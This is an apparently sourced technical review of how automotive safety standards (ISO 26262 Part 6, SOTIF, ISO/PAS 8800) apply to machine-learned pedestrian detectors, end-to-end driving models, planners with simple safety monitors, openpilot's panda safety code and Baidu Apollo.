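The best-known analysis of this problem is by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. Together with Salay and Czarnecki's longer report of 2018, it gives an argument with three premises:

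1. Part 6 assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component must do for safety, and can check each stage of the design against the stage before.
2. A trained component relies on a training set where a programmed one would have a detailed specification, and a training set is always incomplete.
3. People cannot read a neural network's weights as they read code, so they cannot check the implementation by inspecting it.

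If all three are true, a team can't use Part 6's methods to show that the detector meets its safety requirements. Traceability from hazard to code stops at the network.

Salay and colleagues credit the first premise to an earlier study of driver-assistance systems, and it follows from the left side of the V. They qualify it because some levels of a trained component can be specified. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard. Engineers can also write requirements for the image collection, such as how many images should show people at dusk, and check the collection against them.

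Engineers can't write a rule that defines which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. People learn such categories partly from examples, and any list of necessary features will have exceptions. A training set can't substitute for a specification, because it covers only the images in it, while a specification covers every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. Training also can't replace verification, since it fits the network to those same images.

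Partial specifications help with some errors. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which could filter out lamp posts misclassified as pedestrians. But the rule can only reject detections, so it would not fix the network's failure to detect the man with the box.

Perception lacks a complete specification whether the software is learned or written by hand. A hand-written pedestrian detector with rules about legs, heads and movement could pass every review and reach full MC/DC, yet have no rule for a man carrying a cardboard box that hides his upper body. The evidence for it would meet Part 6 more easily than the evidence for a learned detector, but the car would be no safer. Salay and colleagues argue that perception may require machine learning, and that the standard should relax its requirement for a complete specification where none can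 exist.

The third premise is about the technique. Reviewers of the hand-written detector could at least notice that it depends on seeing a head, but reviewers of the trained one have only its weights. Those weights may change greatly if the team retrains the network on slightly different images. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that highlight which parts of an image influenced a network. One showed that a network trained to steer had learned to use lane markings, road edges and parked cars. But nobody had shown that such methods reveal everything a network uses, and engineers mostly used them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

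### How many methods are lost

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units. They sorted these 34 by whether a team could use them on a trained component directly, after adaptation or not at all. About 40% did not apply at all, such as the principle of not using a variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a set of weights. Walk-throughs need adaptation, while fault injection still works, for instance by breaking connections in the network or changing weights at random. Many of the highly recommended techniques that apply directly are for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

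The 40% is a rough guide to what a team loses. The rule on variable names is no loss if there are no variables to confuse. But the study counts the analysis of boundary values as directly applicable, because a tester doesn't need to see inside the component. The boundary for a speed limiter is the limit itself. A tester can also choose boundaries for a pedestrian detector, such as the greatest distance at which it must work, but there is no known boundary between images that show a pedestrian and images that don't.

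Salay and Czarnecki deal with this in the 2018 report by asking which methods depend on a specification and which on a readable implementation. They give each highly recommended method a weight of 2 and each recommended one a weight of 1. The score is the weight of the methods that still apply divided by the weight of all of them, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
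|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, a team can't use about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. If the implementation is unreadable, the team can't use about three quarters of the verification methods, but almost all of the testing methods still work, because a tester can run a component without understanding it. The pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, and the report gives no score for that combination. Any method that fails under one of these conditions also fails under both, so by this measure at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can be used on the detector.

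The weights come from the standard's recommendation marks, so the scores do not measure how many faults each method would have found. Both studies used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The 2018 edition reorganised some tables, which would change the percentages, but its unit design principles are still about variables, pointers and jumps.

Industry engineers came to a similar view. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops about neural networks for perception, held with Swedish companies including Volvo's car and truck makers. It concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks, and names source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing as techniques that do not apply.

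Salay and colleagues would keep each method's purpose but change its form. For example, instead of banning the reuse of variable names, the standard could require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer. They also doubt that more training data alone can make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they recommend requiring fault tolerance, such as two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets. A disagreement between the detectors would reveal a possible error.

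### What SOTIF adds

Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, engineers look for weaknesses in a function that works as designed, and for the conditions that trigger them. The detector, for example, might rely on seeing a head and shoulders, and the trigger would be a large object that hides them. The engineers then change the design, restrict where the car may drive, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

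Mohseni and colleagues describe the aim as reducing both known and unknown dangerous situations. Once someone has thought of a pedestrian with a box, the team can stage that scene many times on a test track or in simulation and report how often the detector fails. Until then, the team can only hope to encounter such a pedestrian by driving a lot or searching systematically through simulated scenes. The evidence consists of an analysis of weaknesses and triggers, test results for known scenarios, and a statistical argument about unknown ones.

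The statistical argument needs a lot of data. Suppose the team wants to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. If it misses none, the number of encounters *n* must satisfy

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 300,000. A single miss raises the number to about 474,000. The encounters must also be independent and typical of real traffic, so a thousand consecutive images of one pedestrian count as one encounter.

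A detector can perform well overall and still perform poorly on a rare group of pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 2,000 carries something large, 300,000 encounters include about 150 such people. Detecting all 150 shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 2% of pedestrians carrying large objects, and 2% is 2,000 times the overall target miss rate.

Failure records also need to state the kind of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example log of 50,000 decisions with four errors, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", all four could have been missed dangers. The paper shows that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

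SOTIF is less helpful for building a better network. Mohseni and colleagues note that it treats the model as a black box and calls for better performance and robustness, which are hard research problems. The score of 0.31 is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, since networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers on images unlike those in their training set. One method for estimating a steering network's uncertainty had to run the network 128 times for each estimate. Salay and Czarnecki objected in 2018 that the SOTIF draft had no requirements for software development comparable to Part 6. The 2022 edition includes some material on machine learning in an annex, but ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject more fully.

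### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, tailors ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends SOTIF to cover their inadequate performance. It applies to series-production vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It also covers AI outside the scope of SOTIF, such as a network that tunes an engine. An annex adapts Part 6 of ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki had attempted six years earlier.

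The main evidence is an assurance argument written for the particular project. ISO explains in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for every use of AI, because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. So there is no table of methods that would make the detector acceptable at ASIL D. The team has to state what the network must achieve, show how it achieved that, and argue that this is enough.

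Much of the evidence concerns data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 stresses links in both directions between each AI safety requirement and the requirements for the dataset. For the man with the box, the chain might look like this:

- The car must not hit a pedestrian who is crossing the road.
- The detector must find pedestrians up to 60 metres away, including those with half of the body hidden, and may miss no more than a stated share of them.
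- The training and test sets must each contain a stated number of partly hidden people, at different distances and in different light, with some carrying large objects.
- Reviewers check that the images meet these numbers and that the labels are correct.
- Testers report the miss rate for partly hidden people separately from the overall rate.
- After launch, the company collects missed detections from the fleet and checks whether they belong to a group that the datasets left out.

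This chain makes image data traceable, as Part 6 does for code. If the detector misses people carrying boxes, engineers can trace the failure to either a missing requirement or data that didn't meet the requirement. But the chain doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of this case before the first accident.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a similar process built around a "data flywheel", a cycle in which new data leads to a better model. Each cycle also produces new weights, and the earlier test results apply only to the old ones. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore gives guidance on retraining, repeating the validation and approving the new model. It also covers differences between the trained model and the version in the car, which engineers often compress to run faster. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a compressed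 detector could miss a pedestrian by giving a score of 0.48 where the original gave 0.53.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards don't provide a way to do this for Level 3 cars. In the example, someone has to choose the "stated share" of pedestrians that the detector may miss, and ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover that choice.

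New projects are meant to make the targets more concrete. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* records an ISO technical report project that began in June 2026. In September, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported on a Chinese-led international standard with Chinese and American project leaders. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard would divide this limit among the AI subsystems. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would reach the limit with one failure a day. Li's limit is also 100,000 times the incident rate that ISO 26262 allows in a proven-in-use argument at ASIL D, so it can be acceptable only if most failures are harmless or something else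 in the car catches them.

The third edition of ISO 26262 may bring some of this into the main standard. In 2024, UL expected the edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, add guidance on training data, extend an annex on configuration, and align with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving systems. The annex is presumably the one in Part 6 that covers calibration data, where rules on storing and changing weights would fit naturally. ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for revision.

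### End-to-end models

The detector discussed so far is one component with a clearly defined function. An end-to-end model replaces the whole chain from perception to planning with a single network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands.

Salay and colleagues advised against allowing end-to-end learning under ISO 26262. The standard depends on dividing a system into components that engineers can understand, specify and test separately. An end-to-end network may develop parts that detect pedestrians, but these parts emerge from training and can change with retraining. Engineers then have no fixed component to which they can assign the requirement to detect pedestrians, or its ASIL. If the car fails to brake for the man with the box, they may not be able to tell whether the network failed to detect him, predicted that he would stop, or planned badly. Salay and colleagues also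 cited a theoretical result that end-to-end training can, in some cases, need exponentially more data than a system of separate components.

The main argument for end-to-end systems is their performance. *Argus* (2025) says that they do not depend on high-definition maps or large sets of handwritten rules, and that they have attracted heavy investment because they perceive well and cope with varied situations. The pedestrian example suggests one reason they perform well. In a conventional stack, the detector discards the man because 0.31 is below its threshold, so the planner receives no sign that something might be there. An end-to-end model can keep this weak evidence, combine it with the movement of a pair of legs under the box, and slow down.

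Supporters can also point out that the conventional division was never as clean as assumed in the standard. The detector in a conventional stack has no complete specification either, and detecting pedestrians correctly doesn't guarantee a safe path. The pedestrian's safety depends on how the whole car behaves, which engineers can test in either design. This is a fair argument for more whole-vehicle testing, but the cause of a failure is harder to find from such tests, and a correction may change the network's behaviour in situations already tested.

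Some designs fall between the two. UniAD, one of three systems tested in *Argus*, trains perception, prediction and planning together but still produces intermediate results that people can examine. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units within neural networks, which could support this approach. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) constructs a safety case for an end-to-end system. The safety case structures the argument, but the team still has to supply convincing evidence for each claim.

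By 2026, carmakers were using end-to-end models in production cars, though often alongside a more conventional system, even though it was not settled how the standards apply to such models. The current version of NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, driving software sold to carmakers, pairs an end-to-end stack with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". NVIDIA offers it for uses from "Level 2++", a marketing term for advanced assistance that the driver still has to supervise, to Level 4. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement, with what NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack.

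The end-to-end side runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and produces a driving decision and an explanation in words. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, the version released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, over 300 times as many as the pedestrian detector in the example. The explanation could help engineers investigate a failure, but the network generates it too, so it is not proof of how the network produced the path. The full system also includes a policy and safety evaluator.

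Other suppliers use conventional safety engineering underneath the learned software. Vimal (2026) reports in *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* that the Chinese driving-software company Momenta and the chipmaker XHeart are building their platform on QNX, an operating system designed for safety-related uses. Part 6 fits an operating system well, but a dependable operating system does not correct the errors of a badly trained detector running on it.

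The two-stack design lets a company base its ISO 26262 argument mainly on the conventional stack, while the end-to-end model does most of the driving. But the conventional stack also has to detect the man with the box. Its perception probably uses neural networks as well, and if both stacks were trained on similar images, both may miss him.

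## Planning, control and safety monitors: which software carries the integrity level

Part 6 of ISO 26262 fits planners badly, even those written entirely by hand in readable C++ without a neural network, because a planner's running time and memory use depend on the traffic around the car. A common solution is to leave the planner at a low ASIL, or at QM, and assign the high ASIL to a much smaller program that checks the planner's output.

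### Search and optimisation under a deadline

Many planners generate candidate paths and score each one. Suppose a planner compares 200 candidates with the predicted positions of 30 road users at 80 moments over the next eight seconds. It must run 480,000 collision checks per cycle. At a crossing with 90 road users, it must run 1.44 million, and the predictions take up three times the memory. A tree search over manoeuvres grows even faster. With five options at each step, eight steps give about 390,000 sequences and ten give nearly 10 million.

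The planner's deadline stays the same however busy the road is. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes the planner in Baidu's open-source driving stack, Apollo, and sets a target of reacting within 100 milliseconds in an emergency. *COLA* (2023) measured delays in Apollo and related prediction and planning time to the number of safety-critical objects, since other objects had less effect. The planner is therefore likely to be slowest when there are many safety-critical objects and the car most needs to react quickly.

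A slow planning cycle can have a mundane cause. In a 40-minute simulator drive described in *Real-Time Joint Simulation of LiDAR Perception and Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2023), the planner's longest cycles came from converting too many waypoints between coordinate systems. Capping the number of waypoints would fix this, but someone has to notice the cause first.

Numerical optimisation brings a different timing problem. In model predictive control (MPC), the software predicts the car's motion over the next few seconds and picks the commands that minimise a cost, such as distance from the lane centre plus discomfort. Engineers often write this as a quadratic program:

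minimise ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* + *f*ᵀ*x*, subject to *Ax* ≤ *b*.

Here *x* is the list of planned commands, *H* and *f* define the cost, and *A* and *b* define the limits, for example on steering angle. One family of solvers starts with a guess about which limits the best answer will reach, solves the resulting simpler problem, and revises the guess if it was wrong. With 20 limits there are over a million possible guesses. A solver normally needs only a few, but Part 6 calls for an upper estimate.

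*A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* (2023) calls the missing guarantee an execution time certificate, meaning a proof that the solver always finishes before the next cycle. If every iteration takes the same number of arithmetic operations, then

worst-case time = maximum iterations × operations per iteration ÷ operations per second.

If an iteration takes 20,000 operations and the processor performs 100 million a second, each iteration takes 0.2 milliseconds, so 50 fit in a 10-millisecond cycle. The paper objects that most developers instead run thousands of experiments and analyse the recorded times, and that many then advertise the average.

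Mathematicians have largely solved the problem of bounding execution time for some controllers. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) addresses the bound directly, and *EIQP* (2025) presents a solver with a certified execution time that also detects when no solution exists. This detection matters because a car may have no path that lets it stay in the lane, keep two metres from a cyclist and brake gently, and the software needs a planned response for that case.

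Planning is harder to treat this way than control. A car can pass a cyclist on the left or wait behind, but a path halfway between the two may hit the cyclist. A quadratic program has no such gaps between its acceptable solutions, so a planner must first choose whether to pass or wait, by search or by rules. For driving stacks as a whole, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still presents the choice of timing model as an open problem.

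It's not clear that the planner's timing varies the most. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) ran eleven models and algorithms on the same input and found that delays varied much more in perception than in planning. *COLA*, by contrast, says neural networks typically have stable timing because their code has no conditional branches. A fixed input also can't show how a crowded scene affects a planner's timing.

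### Schildbach's open issues

Schildbach follows a controller for an automated vehicle through the steps of ISO 26262 and notes where each step becomes difficult. The list has nine issues:

| Step | Open issue | Remedy Schildbach expected in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | (A) The standard leaves out SOTIF and security, which are minor for an airbag but major here | Separate standards |
| Item definition | (B) The number of requirements explodes and may become infinite | Restrict the vehicle to well-defined environments |
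| Hazard analysis | (C) Safety goals are hard to verify for learned, non-deterministic or heavily tuned algorithms | New test methods using simulation and prototypes |
| Hazard analysis | (D) Without a driver, most goals get a high ASIL | Manage complexity |
| Functional safety concept | (E) The standard tacitly assumes that switching off is safe | The 2018 edition's treatment of availability |
| Hardware | (F) The computers are too complex for many detailed analyses | Manage complexity |
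| Software | (G) The V-model is hard to match with agile development | A more abstract 2018 edition |
| Software | (H) Central computers make freedom from interference difficult | Manage complexity |
| Software | (I) Teams rely on open-source tools and libraries developed without the standard | Certified tools and libraries |

"Manage complexity" means using modular designs with clear interfaces and waiting until the technology matures. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a team decide what to do with a planner it has to release next year.

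Issue (C) affects hand-written planners too. A planner might weigh clearance from parked cars against comfort, using a few hundred tuned numbers. If an engineer changes one of these numbers to stop the car from swaying, the car may pass a cyclist half a metre closer, even though the code is the same and still passes its unit tests.

At ASIL D, Schildbach gives a target of at most 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. A control unit sold as a safety element out of context might account for 3 of those, leaving 7 for the sensors, actuators and everything else. Schildbach adds that even these rates would be too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, though real systems usually fail far less often than the targets allow.

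The functional safety concept is the step where a team can avoid developing the whole planner to ASIL D. The measures Schildbach lists for it include redundant components, a transition to a safe state and a supervisor that detects faults. Decomposition can then lower the ASIL of the supervised software.

### A complex planner and a simple monitor

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) accept that certifying the algorithms behind high-level autonomy remains a significant challenge, and they propose designing the vehicle so that it doesn't depend on certifying them. A "monitor/actuator pair" separates the most complex autonomy functions (the "actuator", which here means the driving software, not a motor) from simpler safety functions, to which engineers can apply existing software safety methods. They also propose fault injection as an efficient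 way to test rare cases.

For a steering or braking goal at ASIL D, this could mean a planner at QM(D) and a safety monitor at D(D). The argument needs three premises:

1. The monitor detects every planner output that could violate the safety goal.
2. Whatever makes the planner fail does not also disable the monitor.
3. After rejecting an output, the car can reach a safe state without the planner.

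Schildbach's warning that independent teams tend to make the same programming errors applies less to a monitor than to two copies of a planner, because the monitor's task is easier. In the example with 30 road users, the monitor compares one path with each road user at 80 moments. That takes 2,400 checks instead of 480,000, and a programmer can write them as a loop with a fixed maximum number of iterations.

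The idea is older than automated cars. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei et al., 2023) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which switches from a high-performance controller to a safety controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. The paper also describes an aircraft version, in which a monitor predicts the aircraft's future state and hands guidance to a deterministic program if the aircraft would leave its permitted envelope.

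### A stopping-distance monitor

A minimal monitor for a car could check whether the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle on its path. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. The reaction time runs from the moment the sensor records the obstacle until the brakes take hold. With *t* = 0.3 seconds, the results are:

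| Speed | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² | Snow, 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 11 m | 16 m | 28 m |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 39 m | 56 m | 106 m |
| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 84 m | 122 m | 234 m |

At 72 km/h on a dry road, the monitor passes the planner's command if the nearest obstacle is 45 metres away and brakes if it is 39 metres away. The function takes about ten lines of C, uses no recursion or heap memory, and needs only a few tests for full MC/DC.

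The simple formula, however, wrongly assumes constant speed during the reaction time, when the planner may be accelerating the car. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes take hold and needs about 41.5 metres to stop, not 39.3. A conservative monitor therefore calculates stopping distance using the highest acceleration that the planner can command.

Choosing the braking deceleration *a* is harder. At 72 km/h, a monitor set to 6 m/s² intervenes at 39 metres on a wet road where the car needs 56. If the monitor is always set for snow, it requires 106 metres of clear road, which no car will get in city traffic. The car therefore has to estimate grip while driving, and that estimate inherits the monitor's ASIL.

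The monitor's safety depends on its built-in assumption about how quickly the car in front can stop. If that car is also doing 72 km/h and can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it will travel at least 25 metres before stopping, so a gap of about 14 metres is enough. But if it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the following car needs nearly the full 39 metres.

A collision check can also miss other dangers. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which proposes a monitor for a planner whose inner workings are unknown, gives the example of a path that hits nothing but exceeds the friction limit. A bend with a radius of 50 metres, taken at 72 km/h, needs 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than the tyres in the table can provide even on a dry road. Cornering also uses grip needed for braking. If the tyres provide 6 m/s² in total and the bend takes 5, only about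 3.3 is left for braking, and the stopping distance grows from 39 to 66 metres. Checking for each such case adds code to the monitor, which reduces the advantage of its small size.

### When the planner and monitor share their perception

The monitor needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it takes this from the same list of objects as the planner, it can catch a planner that ignores a pedestrian on the list, but not a detector that has missed a pedestrian, because that pedestrian isn't on the list.

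Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths arise because an object is missing from the object list that the planner and monitor share, the monitor accepts all of those paths. A dangerous path then gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

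*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) likewise ties decomposition to the independence and diversity of the redundant subsystems. A separate sensor path can provide some of both. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points to a perception monitor based on an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and marks which contain something. The monitor only has to register that a cell is occupied, not recognise a pedestrian, so it may also brake for steam or an empty bag.

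Published designs vary in how separate their safety checks are from the planners. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based planner and a learned one, and replaces their internal safety checks with a single verifier. The verifier rejects a path if it predicts a collision within two seconds for which the car would be at fault. Both the verifier and the rule-based planner assume that other road users move at constant velocity, so both wrongly predict that a pedestrian about to turn into the road will keep going straight.

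The two-second horizon also limits what the verifier can prevent. The original checks applied only below 5 m/s, with braking at 4.05 m/s². *Mosaic* removes that speed restriction. At the same braking rate, a car that first reacts two seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 58 km/h, and any delay lowers that figure. *Mosaic* is a research framework, and its interface would accept a stronger verifier.

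Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths from the company's generative model. That model also produces signals for validating the paths. The validation layer may have other inputs that catch the model's errors, but the description doesn't show how independent the layer is of the model.

### When stopping is not safe

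Switching off or stopping after a fault works well for a delivery robot on a pavement. But a car that stops in its lane on a motorway becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind, and one that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than before. Schildbach's issue (E) is that an automated vehicle has to remain operational after a fault, at least until it reaches what SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

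A false alarm is therefore dangerous too. If a monitor wrongly stops a car once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day will have ten such stops a day. Suppose the hazard analysis assigns ASIL B to an unnecessary stop on a motorway. A planner bug that keeps producing unacceptable paths then violates an ASIL B safety goal every time the monitor correctly stops the car, so the planner can't be QM for that goal, however good the monitor is.

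To do more than stop, the car needs a fallback that can steer to the hard shoulder. If the nearest safe place is 500 metres away and the car drives there at 60 km/h, the fallback has to work for 30 seconds, and so do power, steering, brakes and some perception. Such a fallback is a small planner, and it has to meet the high ASIL. One way to keep it small is to have the main planner supply an emergency manoeuvre with every path. The monitor checks both, and if the next path fails the check, the car follows the last manoeuvre that passed. This removes most of the computation from the fallback, but a manoeuvre that was safe when the monitor checked it may not be safe five seconds later if a motorcyclist has moved up alongside.

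Carmakers also usually rely on the human driver to handle failures that nobody anticipated, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* observes. The driver is hard to replace in this role because a monitor checks only for dangers that its designers thought of. Without a driver, the split still works for a well-defined danger such as excessive steering, provided that the car has a fallback, but it is a much weaker argument for the safety of the whole vehicle.

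### openpilot: strict rules for the code that limits commands

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma, applies the split at Level 2, where a driver must watch the road. The driving model runs on comma's main device. Its commands pass through the panda, a small microcontroller board that connects the device to the car's network and can block them.

This arrangement has remained while the driving model has changed completely. In 2024, according to *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, Python code called an MPC solver to plan the car's speed. *openpilot 0.10* replaced MPC with a learned model for steering and, in one of the two driving modes, for speed. *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, introduced a driving model trained entirely in a learned simulator. None of this software has to follow MISRA C.

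The safety code carries the integrity level. According to comma's *Safety* page, as of August 2026, the company applies "strict coding guidelines (like MISRA C : 2012)" to the safety-relevant parts of openpilot. The two main requirements for these parts are that the driver must always be able to take over immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

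The C code that enforces this is now in comma's opendbc repository, and *Welcome to panda* says that comma compiles it into the panda's firmware. The panda starts in a silent mode that sends nothing to the car. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a variable called `controls_allowed` determines whether control messages may pass. Turning on cruise control sets it, and braking clears it.

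*opendbc* lists the checks that run on changes to the code. The free tool cppcheck looks for general errors and MISRA C:2012 violations, strict compiler settings turn warnings into errors, and unit tests cover each supported car variant. Another test inserts MISRA violations to see whether the checker finds them. comma also alters the safety logic to see whether the unit tests fail, and a new program cut the time this takes from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. Because the safety checks compare values with thresholds, the developers mainly test values near those thresholds.

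comma enforces 100% line coverage for the safety tests, which is roughly statement coverage. If the steering checks had to meet ASIL D, the team would normally need branch coverage and MC/DC as well. The deliberate changes to the logic may catch some of what line coverage misses. comma says that it "observes" ISO 26262 guidelines, but the *Safety* page gives no ASIL for the code and no independent assessment.

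The steering limits show how much the design depends on the driver. comma follows ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping systems, and says that under its limits, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. iTeh's *Intelligent transport systems*, a summary of that standard, gives example limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for how quickly that acceleration builds up. The car would move a metre in 0.8 seconds at a constant 3 m/s², or in 1.1 seconds with the gradual build-up, so comma's figure is plausible.

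A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. A wrong command within the safety code's limits can therefore take it over the line in about a second. An attentive driver has a chance to correct this, but without one, the code would not prevent a crash.

comma is open about this dependence, and writes that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option". It goes too far in adding that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else on the main device. The first principle of its safety model is that the driver pays attention, and the camera-based system that monitors the driver is separate from the panda's code. comma's rules for modified versions are more cautious, and forbid weakening either the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands.

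### Apollo's control software behind a hypervisor

In *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues (2021) tried to divide Apollo, a software stack meant to drive without human intervention, between two operating systems. Apollo normally runs on Linux, which supports GPUs and many sensors but is large and hard to certify. Their design leaves perception, localisation, prediction and planning on Linux. It moves control, communication with the car's network and Apollo's emergency component (the guardian) to Erika, a small real-time operating system used in cars. A hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one computer, separates the two sides.

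They built only part of this. Apollo doesn't use the guardian or the normal network component in simulation, and the team had no car, so it moved only the control component. Control runs every 10 milliseconds and looked simple, but it depended on several libraries written with Linux in mind:

- The message library protobuf needed Linux-style threads, which Erika lacks, so the team rewrote parts of it.
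- The control algorithms read their settings from files, so the team added a small file system.
- The compiled component came to about 6 megabytes and overwrote memory that Erika needed to start, so the team changed Erika's memory layout.

The researchers ran the original Apollo and the divided version for 15 minutes each, with the simulator on a second computer. They timed how long the control component took to turn a planned path, a position estimate or a report on the car's state into a command. The two versions had very similar distributions of these times, on plots that extend to 400 milliseconds for planned paths, 160 for positions and 250 for the car's state. The researchers conclude that the added delay is almost negligible.

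So the division slows the software only slightly, at least in simulation. The measurements don't establish an upper limit on the delay, and Belluardo and colleagues leave a worst-case analysis of Apollo's messaging framework to future work. The critical side now also includes qpOASES, the control component's open-source solver for quadratic programs. Recompiling the solver for Erika doesn't qualify it under Part 8 or limit its number of iterations. Erika's own certificate is for OSEK/VDX, a standard for operating systems in vehicle control units, not for an ASIL.

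The prototype doesn't achieve freedom from interference either. Its hypervisor, KVM, runs on top of Linux, so a Linux crash would also stop Erika and the control component. The team chose KVM because it was convenient for a demonstrator, but a product would need a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware.

When a fault occurs, the guardian, which the experiment left out, brakes hard if the ultrasonic sensors have failed or detect an obstacle, and otherwise brings the car to a gentle stop. Belluardo and colleagues consider this too little and propose a fallback controller, which they had not built, on the Erika side that could drive without Linux, using simple sensors such as radar.

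## How far research and open-source driving software is from the requirements

Baidu publishes Apollo's source code, so outsiders can compare it with ISO 26262, which they can't do for most commercial driving stacks. Researchers have also examined Autoware and many smaller perception programs. Their results are easy to misread because they cover three different problems: violations of coding rules, missing evidence that the required development process was followed, and actual faults.

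A function that converts a wheel-speed reading to metres per second can fall short in three ways, each of which can occur without the others. It may break a coding rule, for example by returning from two places where Part 6 recommends a single exit. It may lack process evidence because nobody wrote down what it must do or which safety goal depends on it. It may also contain a fault, such as a wrong conversion factor. A tool can find most broken rules in minutes, and a good test will probably find the fault, but if nobody wrote the requirement, no tool can supply the reasoning behind it.

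### Apollo and the Part 6 tables

*Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani et al., 2019) compares Apollo with many of Part 6's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. Tabani and colleagues note that automated-driving software is larger and more complex than other software in the car, and that much of it comes from the mainstream market rather than a safety-critical field. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) summarises the result as significant compliance gaps, particularly in modules that rely on GPU deep-learning libraries.

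The assessment is now out of date. Baidu released Apollo 5.0 in June 2019 and 9.0 in December 2023, and has since released 10.0. Later studies of Apollo mostly look at one aspect of one version, so they don't show how a current release would do against the same tables.

Apollo's code stayed large between versions 5.0 and 7.0. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, counted 621,324 lines in version 5.0, of which 566,127 were C or C++. *Technical Report* (2022), a security analysis, reports more than 500,000 lines of C++ in version 7.0.

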